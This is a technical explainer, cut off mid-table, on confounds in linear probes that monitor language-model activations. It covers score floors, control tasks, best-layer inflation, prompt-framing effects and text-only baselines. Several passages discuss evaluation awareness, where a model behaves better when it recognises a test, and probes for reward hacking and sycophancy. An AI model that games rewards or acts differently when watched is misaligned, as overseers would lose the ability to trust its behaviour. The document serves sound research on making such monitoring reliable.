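# Confounds in probing language model activations for monitoring

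## What a probe measures and what a monitor needs to know

A probe is a small classifier that makes predictions from a neural network's internal activations. For a language model, it might predict that the coming answer is wrong, that a statement is false, or that a user is preparing a cyberattack. Developers use probes as monitors by running them alongside the model, with a high score triggering a warning or a closer check. But a probe can perform well because of a confound, which is something other than the target property that varies with the label. If a model tends to fail on long questions, a probe trained to detect wrong answers may simply detect long questions.

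The method began with image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network. They likened these probes to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) then trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of language models processing them. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model.

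Interest in probing activations is high now because reading what a model writes, the usual way to monitor it, is becoming less dependable, and reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to pass through its activations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability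 across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expect written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow more intelligent, and name actions and activations as other things to monitor.

Probes also cost less to run than a second language model, because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a second model check every exchange could double the bill. That work informed the probes that Google DeepMind runs in its public Gemini models.

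### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer $l$ it is simply a sum:

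$$h^{(l)} = e + u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} + \dots + u^{(l)}$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and $u^{(k)}$ is what layer $k$ added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer removes it. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the last token of a question can carry information about the whole question. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At a middle layer, it may mix the topic, the format of the prompt, partial results and a half-formed prediction. Confounds are hard to avoid because a probe has access to all of this information.

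After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. Output confidence is how concentrated that distribution is. If only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the largest probability (max-softmax) is 0.7 and the entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, is 0.80. If the three were almost equally likely, max-softmax would fall to about 0.33 and entropy would rise to 1.10. A third common measure is the log-probability of the answer the model gave. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute all three measures without training a probe.

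### Building a linear probe

A linear probe scores a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, $s = w \cdot h + b$, while the model itself stays frozen. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built one to predict, before a model has produced a single token of its answer, whether that answer will be correct. Their procedure is typical:

1. Collect activations. They ran trivia questions from a public dataset, TriviaQA, through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token of each question.
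2. Attach labels. The model answered each question, and they marked the answer right or wrong against the reference.
3. Fit the weights. They averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers and took the difference between the two averages as $w$. A common alternative, which Kramár and colleagues use, is to adjust $w$ and $b$ step by step until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.
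4. Choose a layer. They reserved 10,000 questions for this step alone. Early layers did poorly, and scores levelled off around the middle of the network.
5. Score held-out cases. They divided the remaining questions into five parts, fitted on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation.

Fitting the probe takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and 2,560 labelled questions worked as well as the full set of 48,540. The drawback of needing so little time and data is that it is easy to try many probes and report the best.

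As a toy example, suppose an activation had only two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Three wrong answers in the training data have activations (3, 4), (4, 2) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 3). Three right answers have (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $w = (2, 1)$. If we set the zero point halfway between the averages, at (3, 2.5), the score is $2x + y - 8.5$, and a high score predicts an error. This score gives the following results on seven held-out cases.

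| Held-out case | Activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 3.5 | wrong |
| B | (5, 0) | 1.5 | right |
| C | (3, 3) | 0.5 | right |
| D | (3, 2) | −0.5 | wrong |
| E | (2, 2) | −2.5 | right |
| F | (1, 3) | −3.5 | right |
| G | (1, 1) | −5.5 | right |

The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a wrong answer) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Two wrong answers and five right ones make ten pairs. Case A outscores all five right answers and case D outscores three, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

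AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine how a monitor would perform at a particular threshold. With the threshold at zero, this probe catches one of the two errors and raises a false alarm on two of the five correct answers. At the same rates, a monitor checking 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong, would flag 5 errors and 396 correct answers, even though the AUROC is still 0.8.

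The score also depends on which token's activations the probe reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, for errors on TriviaQA. Their probes scored 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token containing the answer ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut). The score depends on the data too. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalize to long ones, a weakness that testing on held-out short prompts would not have exposed.

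### Five explanations for a score of 0.8

Take a probe that predicts a model's wrong answers at an AUROC of 0.8. The natural reading is that the activations contain a sign of the model's own error. At least five other explanations fit the same number:

- *An artefact of the search.* The builder tried many layers, tokens and settings, and the best of many noisy results looked good by luck.
- *Cues in the text.* Wrong answers cluster in questions with a certain topic, wording or format, and the probe picks up on those.
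- *Question difficulty.* The probe recognises questions that most models get wrong, and nothing in it is specific to this model.
- *Output confidence.* The probe reproduces how sure or unsure the next-token distribution already looks.
- *Information the final layer already holds.* The probe finds at a middle layer something that a classifier trained on the last layer would recover just as well.

These explanations overlap. Hard questions often have telltale wording, and models tend to be less confident on them, so one probe can draw on several sources. If the score is an artefact of the search, there is no signal. In the other four cases the signal is real, but it may be possible to get it without the activations.

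The trivia probe shows that a single score can leave unclear what a probe measures. On TriviaQA, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.804 with a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. A classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text, and none of Llama's activations, reached 0.852, so the probe could have been relying only on information in the text. They then tested both, without refitting, on simple arithmetic questions. The probe scored 0.858 and the text classifier 0.528, barely better than guessing, so the cues the text classifier had learned cannot fully explain the probe's performance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, both scored close to chance.

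Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the transfer as evidence of a genuine signal of self-competence in the model. Their comparisons don't establish this, because difficulty or output confidence could also transfer from trivia to arithmetic. They compared the probe with the confidence the model states when asked for a percentage, which was useless on TriviaQA (0.502), but not with the next-token distribution. They also found that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" were at the low extreme of the probe's scale, and they suggest that the direction may represent confidence.

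### Three claims that reports run together

Reports of successful probes tend to slide between three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that *the label can be predicted from the activation*. Alain and Bengio ask whether a given part of a model contains any information about some factor. A held-out AUROC clearly above what the procedure would score with no signal is enough to show that it does. Of the five explanations, only the artefact of the search could undermine this claim.

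A stronger claim is that *the activation adds to what an observer already has*. This is true if a predictor given both the activation and the observer's existing evidence beats one given only the existing evidence. Comparing two AUROCs is a poor test of this, because a probe with the lower score may still catch errors that the other method misses. The trivia probe's AUROC of 0.804 against 0.852 therefore does not prove it redundant. The result also varies with the task. Orgad and colleagues compared probes at the answer token with a simple confidence measure, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe scored 0.83 against 0.79 on TriviaQA, and 0.93 against 0.61 on Winobias, which tests for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to.

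A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the input that the text lacks. They can still add to the text in a practical sense, by putting information into a form that a classifier can use with little compute. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as raw computer code and once as a picture. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person in time to escape. Whether an activation adds anything therefore depends on the observer and the tools they have. A company running its own model can inspect the final layer, while an outside auditor may have only the transcript, so the same probe might be worthless to the company but valuable to the auditor.

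No probe score can establish the strongest claim, that *the model itself uses the information*. Carmichael (2026) states in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that his measure captures what a linear readout can extract, which may differ from what the model's computation uses. Orgad and colleagues found cases where the correct answer could be identified from the activations but the model kept producing a wrong one. Evidence that the model uses the information has to come from an intervention such as steering, which adds a direction to the activations during generation to see whether behaviour changes.

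Monitoring usually requires only the claim that a probe adds information. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the aim of monitoring as telling what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A flag that catches mistakes other methods miss serves that aim whether or not the model relies on the underlying signal. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task, and built probes to detect it. Such a signal is enough for a detector, but that the model *knows* it is cheating is a further claim, which matters when someone wants to infer intent or change the behaviour by editing the activations.

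### The order of the checks

Each of the five explanations has a check that can expose it. Since a bad result early on can save the cost of the rest, the cheap checks should come first:

1. *Find the score floor.* Refit the probe on shuffled labels or control tasks and score some random directions. This needs only the saved activations.
2. *Train a text-only baseline.* Give a classifier the same labels and the words alone. This needs no access to the model's internals.
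3. *Test for difficulty.* Train a probe on a second model's activations and see how well it predicts the first model's errors. The second model has to read every question, but it can be a small one and need not answer.
4. *Remove output confidence.* Hold it fixed with a partial correlation and see how much of the probe's score survives. This needs the next-token distribution for every case, and so a fresh run of the monitored model if nobody saved it.
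5. *Compare with the final layer.* Train a separate predictor on the last layer's activations and see what the middle layer still adds. This requires saving a second set of activations and fitting a second predictor.

Anyone who stored the next-token distributions along with the activations can use those distributions to remove the effect of output confidence before testing for difficulty.

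## Finding what a probe scores when there is nothing to find

A probe's score means little until we know the score floor, which is the score the same procedure gets when there is nothing relevant to find. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but the floor is often higher. In the toy example above, with two wrong answers and five right ones, a random ordering reaches 0.8 or better in 4 of the 21 possible arrangements, or 19% of the time. More data makes such high scores less likely by chance, but searching for a good layer and surface differences between the two classes can still raise the floor.

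### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies probes that use the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. A high score might mean that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech, or that the probe recognises each word and has memorised its usual label.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each distinct word is randomly given one of 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo, the model being probed, never learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control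 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the neural network can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

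Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task is trivial. A lookup table can solve it by returning the label each word had in training and guessing the most common label for new words. Selecting for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memory when it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high control score can only come from the probe. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random labels. This made it the least selective method tested by that measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

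A bigger problem for monitoring is that selectivity doesn't detect confounds, because it only measures how much a probe could have memorised. Real labels often correlate with the format of the prompt or the difficulty of the question, while random labels don't. A probe that detects errors from the prompt's format will score well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

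Control tasks also need a unit that recurs, such as a word, but a monitor's cases are usually whole prompts that each appear once. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as the recurring unit instead. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which leaves position as predictive as before but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The same method works for any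 confound that researchers can identify and record. For example, shuffling labels among prompts with the same format shows how well a probe can score from format alone.

### Other ways to remove the signal

Three further controls each take away something different.

| Control | Procedure | What a clearly higher real score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Permute the training labels and refit the probe | The probe fitted noise |
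| Random direction | Replace the probe's weights with random numbers | Any direction would have done as well |
| Untrained network | Compute the activations with random model weights | The words and the architecture suffice, without anything the model learned |

An untrained probe, with its weights still at their random starting values, is a random direction. Names for these baselines vary. For example, *CG-Probes* (2026) calls plain label shuffling a control task, although the shuffled labels have no structure for a probe to memorise.

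A probe on an untrained network can score almost as well as one on a trained network. When Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, a linear probe labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's trained first layer.

A probe can score above the range of probes trained on shuffled labels and still score below some random directions. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) altered a year in each of a set of biographies, then asked Qwen2.5-7B to split them into separate claims. The model sometimes copied the altered year and sometimes restored the true one from memory. Yen trained a probe on a different dataset, in which a passage contradicts what the model remembers, and applied it without refitting to 108 restored claims and 62 copied ones. At layer 25 the probe scored 0.84, above the shuffled-label range, but 2.5% of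 random directions scored 0.91 or more. At layer 28, the last layer, the probe scored 0.98, while the middle 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91.

Random directions did so well because the two groups of claims are very easy to tell apart. A probe fitted directly on them scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer, so the activations clearly contain the label. It is unclear whether the transferred probe found a conflict between text and memory or just one of the many directions that happen to separate these claims. Shuffled labels are the right control for showing that a label can be predicted from the activations, but showing that a direction carries a named concept from one dataset to another also requires comparison with random directions.

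Both controls need enough repetitions. With $K$ random draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, and correcting for tests across many layers multiplies it by the number of layers. Yen's 100 shuffles could not give a p-value below 0.0099, or 0.21 after correcting for 21 layers, so that test could not have reached significance. Getting below 0.05 would have taken at least 420 shuffles. With 2,000 random directions, only layer 28 passed, and only under two of Yen's three ways of drawing the directions.

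### The cost of picking the best layer

Even with no signal at all, an AUROC on finite data will miss 0.5 by some amount. If scores have no relation to labels, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 200 of each, this is $\sqrt{401/480{,}000}$, or about 0.029.

Suppose the builder tries 20 layers and reports the one whose score is furthest from 0.5, flipping the probe's sign if the score is below 0.5. If the layers were independent, the largest of the 20 deviations from 0.5 would average about 2.2 standard deviations, or 0.06. A probe with no information would then typically score 0.56, and in one search out of twenty it would reach 0.587.

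This inflation is modest, but it grows quickly when one class is rare, as errors and misbehaviour usually are. With 10 positives and 390 negatives, still 400 examples in total, the standard deviation is 0.093 and the best of 20 layers would typically reach 0.70.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in four models and four writing styles. With shuffled training labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, which looks like chance. But their main results use the best layer for each model and style, chosen on the test cases, so the fair comparison is with the best-layer scores for shuffled labels, which average 0.557 and go as high as 0.622. The real probes score 0.71 to 0.77, still well above that baseline.

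Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so searching 20 layers gives fewer than 20 independent tries, and the inflation is somewhat smaller than calculated. Real floors are still often well above 0.56, for a reason unrelated to searching.

### Why an arbitrary direction can separate the classes

The formula for $\sigma$ assumes that scores are unrelated to labels. A random direction meets that assumption only if the two classes have the same average activation. They rarely do, because the prompts differ in length, wording or layout, and a model's activations reflect all of these across many dimensions. A random direction will therefore usually line up partly with the difference between the averages.

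Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It worries safety researchers because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for evaluation awareness on Llama 3.3 70B that reached an AUROC of 0.816. They compared it with random directions, which averaged 0.517, and with classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters in the prompt (0.598). They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features and was not just exploiting spurious correlations.

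The spread of scores from random directions is more informative than their average. A random direction is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, so scores of 0.6 and 0.4 cancel out to an average of 0.5. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports a similar probe that scored 0.814 at its best layer on 120 test items. Ten random directions at that layer averaged 0.476, with a standard deviation of 0.102. If the items split evenly between the classes, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.053, so the random directions were picking up real differences between the prompts. If each direction's sign is chosen to give the higher score, a typical random direction scores about 0.08 above chance, even before any search over layers.

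Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, gives a rough formula for the size of the effect. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma$ the covariance of activations within a class, whose trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the variance over all dimensions. For a random direction,

$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

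Here $d'$ is the gap between the classes along that direction, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the ratio were 0.001, a random direction would score 0.509. At 0.06 it would score 0.57, which is about what Noël's measurements imply. The observed average for a single layer was higher, at 0.599. The formula is accurate only to an order of magnitude, since it assumes that both classes vary in the same way and does not predict which models have higher floors.

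### How the prompt can decide the result

Studies using evaluation-awareness probes disagree about whether larger models are better at noticing tests. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rise with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models and found no such pattern. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

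Both studies took the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, used it as a direction, and scored it on the same 400 items from a public dataset. Noël noticed that the method does not specify which contrasting prompts to use. He wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in all twelve framings. For each pair, he built a direction and recorded the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 across all layers.

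The table below gives this distance for Qwen2.5 at four sizes, in billions of parameters. The three rows differ only in their ordinary-use framing. They all use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team.

| Ordinary-use framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
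| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first framing would report that awareness grows with size, and one who chose the third would report that it shrinks. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The correlations reported by Manek and by Chaudhary and colleagues both fall within the range of these 36.

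A correlation over four points could be noise, so Noël split the scoring items into halves and recomputed the slope for every pair of framings on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.874 after the standard correction for using half the data. The slopes are therefore stable, but they reflect the framing. The directions also depend on the framing. Two directions built from the same framings on different items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37.

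### How many framings a comparison needs

Noël then split the variation in scores into its sources. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8%. The interaction between model and framing accounted for much more, so the ranking of the models changes with the framing.

The reliability of a comparison between models is the share of the variance in their scores that reflects lasting differences between them. For $k$ framings and $n$ blocks of scoring items it is

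$$\text{reliability} = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{F}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{R}{k\,n}}$$

where $M$ is the variance between models, $F$ the variance from the interaction between model and framing, $I$ the variance from the interaction between model and items, and $R$ whatever is left. Researchers conventionally ask for a reliability of 0.80.

Noël's results let us put numbers in. If we set $M$ to 1, they imply that $F$ is about 47 and $I$ about 3.5. Noël divided the items into four blocks. Leaving out the residual term, which could only lower the result, one framing gives

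$$\frac{1}{1 + 47 + 3.5/4} \approx 0.02$$

Collecting unlimited items hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the 47. Using nine framings raises the reliability to 0.14. With four blocks of items, even unlimited framings would raise it to at most 0.54, so on these estimates adding framings can't bring it to 0.80.

Noël's recommendation of about nine framings depends on the charitable assumption that models really differ as much as the published scores suggest. For a second model family, OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models were larger, the formula gave ten without that assumption. A stricter analysis, which treats the evaluation and ordinary-use framings as separate choices, requires 56 evaluation framings, while the published studies used one.

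### Directions with no content

The 400 scoring items make the task easy, whatever the framing, because the evaluation items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary-use items are real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier on only word counts, and it separated held-out items with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" pointed to a test, and "write" and "message" to real use. Nguyen and colleagues had checked prompt length and special characters, but those checks scored 0.584 and 0.598 and picked up almost none of this difference. The word-count result means that a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than format. It doesn't show that text features outperform the probe, because the word-count classifier was trained on these items and the probe wasn't.

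Noël then measured the floor directly, using the materials Manek had released. Manek's direction is the average of about 200 activation differences, each between a question with one answer letter attached and the same question with the other. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging them, and repeated this 200 times. Each repeat produced a direction from the same prompts and procedure, but with the meaning scrambled.

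Across four models and two prompt formats, these content-free directions scored between 70% and 116% as far from 0.5 as the published value. For the 7B model, the published distance was 0.190, while the floor set by the content-free directions was 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. For the 0.5B model, the published distance of 0.211 was two standard deviations above the floor with one format and level with it with the other, and Manek's released code doesn't record which format produced the published figure. No model's published distance was two standard deviations above the floor with both formats.

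The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël also built directions for refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Across both concepts, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations.

### What survived the reanalysis

The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up when Noël subtracted an estimate of how much of each score came from picking the best layer. The correlation between score and model size dropped only from 0.600 to 0.561, because picking the best layer raised scores about as much for small models as for big ones. This was the only correction Noël could apply. Scrambling the directions would be a harder test, but it would have required running all 15 models again, which he didn't do. The result also still depends on a single choice of prompts.

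Manek's main claim, that the best layer for reading evaluation awareness moves from late in small models to early in large ones, held up less well. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer was 97% of the way through the 3B model and 3% of the way through the 32B model. But when several layers score almost equally well, small changes in the data determine which one scores highest. Noël resampled the scoring items and found that the position of the best layer varied across 26% of the network in the median case, and up to 83%. The shift may be real, but comparing one best layer per model can't establish it.

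Noël's 0.8% and reliability estimates also call for some caution, because they come from four models in one family. When he repeated the analysis on two other families, the models' share of the variance was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. In both, the choice of framing could still produce a correlation of either sign, and the models' interaction with framing was still larger than their interaction with items. The study evaluates a measurement method and leaves open whether models represent being tested. A model could have a clear internal sense of being tested that this method measures badly.

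### Choosing a layer and reporting the search

Researchers can easily avoid the inflation that comes from picking the best layer if they pick it using data that plays no part in the final score. The trivia probe study did this by reserving 10,000 questions. With less data, cross-validation inside the training set also works. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the training data into five parts, tests each of 32 layers on the part left out, and takes the earliest layer with the highest score.

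Related examples have to stay on the same side of every train-test split. Yen's training data consisted of pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, because each test example closely resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56%.

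Sometimes there are too few positive cases to set any aside for choosing a layer. One option is to fix the layer in advance. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten positives, and for their spam detector they used a layer that had done well in earlier work. Another option is to report the result from the layer that scores best on the test data and say so, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does. The floor then has to be computed with the same search, choosing the best layer again for every shuffle or random direction.

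Choosing the layer honestly removes only the luck of the search. A random direction at a layer fixed in advance can still score well above 0.5 if the classes look different, so a held-out layer is no substitute for a floor. A reader who wants to judge a probe's score needs to know:

- how many layers, token positions and settings the builder tried, and which data decided between them;
- the score at every layer, so that a flat curve with an arbitrary peak is visible;
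- the floor from shuffled labels and from random directions, with the number of draws, the average and the spread, and whether scores below 0.5 were flipped;
- the exact wording of any contrasting prompts, with a separate result for each wording;
- how the activations were processed, including which tokens went into an average and whether long prompts were cut.

The last item can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, and the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. At one point, a change in how a file encoded its line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

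## Ruling out cues in the wording and format of the text

A score well above its floor shows that the activations contain something that correlates with the label, often something visible in the text. Researchers seldom find positive and negative examples of a property in the same place. In datasets for evaluation awareness, such as the one Noël examined, the positives are usually test questions, often from published benchmarks, and the negatives are real requests from users. A probe can then score well just by detecting which source a prompt came from.

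It is easy to work out how much a single cue can contribute. Suppose a feature of the text, such as lettered answer options, appears in a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives. A classifier that uses this feature alone scores

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

If 90% of the evaluation prompts and 20% of the ordinary ones have lettered options, this cue alone scores 0.85, higher than any evaluation-awareness probe described so far. Researchers can measure how well the text alone predicts the label and credit the probe only with any improvement over that. Or they can build a dataset in which $p$ and $q$ are equal, so that the cue scores 0.5, no better than chance.

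### Measuring what the text alone gives

A text-only baseline has the same labels and the same training and test cases as the probe, but its only input is the words. The usual choice is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) followed by logistic regression:

1. *Count the words.* Give every word in the training prompts its own position in a long vector, and record how often it occurs in each prompt. Many versions also count pairs of neighbouring words.
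2. *Give rare words more weight.* Multiply each count by $\ln(N/n_w)$, where $N$ is the number of prompts and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$. Among 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in 900 gets a weight of 0.11 and a word that occurs in 50 gets 3.0. Software packages use slight variations on this formula.
3. *Fit a coefficient for each word.* Logistic regression multiplies each weighted count $x_w$ by a learned coefficient $\beta_w$, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, $P = 1/(1 + e^{-(b + \sum_w \beta_w x_w)})$.
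4. *Score the held-out cases,* using the same measure as for the probe.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that a logistic regression on word counts is the same kind of classifier as a logistic-regression probe on activations. A gap between their scores should therefore reflect the input and not the method.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the best baseline by more than noise. Kazei put 784 factual questions to small models, which could answer correctly, refuse, or confabulate (confidently give a wrong answer). The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. For each label, Kazei fitted four baselines. The first used TF-IDF, and the second used simple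 features such as the question's length, the year it mentions and the number of capitalised words. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a category for whether the question was well known, obscure, or about events after the model's training cutoff. The margin is the accuracy of the probe at its best layer minus that of the best baseline. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were as follows.

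| What the probe predicts | Guessing the commoner class | Best baseline | Probe | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, pre-cutoff questions | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, post-cutoff questions | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

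On pre-cutoff questions, the correctness probe is 32 points better than guessing but only 3 points better than the baseline. The refusal probe's margin is much clearer, at about four times the variation between test folds. Every refusal came on a post-cutoff question, so the probe might have been detecting recent years in the text. But the margin was no smaller when Kazei kept only post-cutoff questions, where that cue is much less useful.

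Small margins over the baseline call for caution because the probe's accuracy is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four attempts, so the expected margin is slightly positive even when there is no signal. The margins also depend on how the answers are labelled. When a stricter grader relabelled them, the refusal probe's margin over TF-IDF fell from 7.7 points to 3.9, while the correctness probe's rose from 6.0 to 9.8.

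A margin measured on one model also doesn't reliably predict the margin on another. On balanced samples from PopQA, another set of factual questions, the correctness probe's margin averaged 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin was only 5.8. Kazei suspects the gap comes from a stage of Llama's training that targeted factual accuracy, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

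### How margins vary with the property

Some properties are much more visible in the text than others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built probes for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user. In their conversations, a user makes a claim, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." The probe detects whether the assistant's next reply gives in. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and must decide at each point whether to speak. Their probe predicts that decision. Both studies compared their probes with TF-IDF classifiers, and the table gives the AUROC of each probe and classifier.

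| Property and model | Text only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy about facts, Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.98 |
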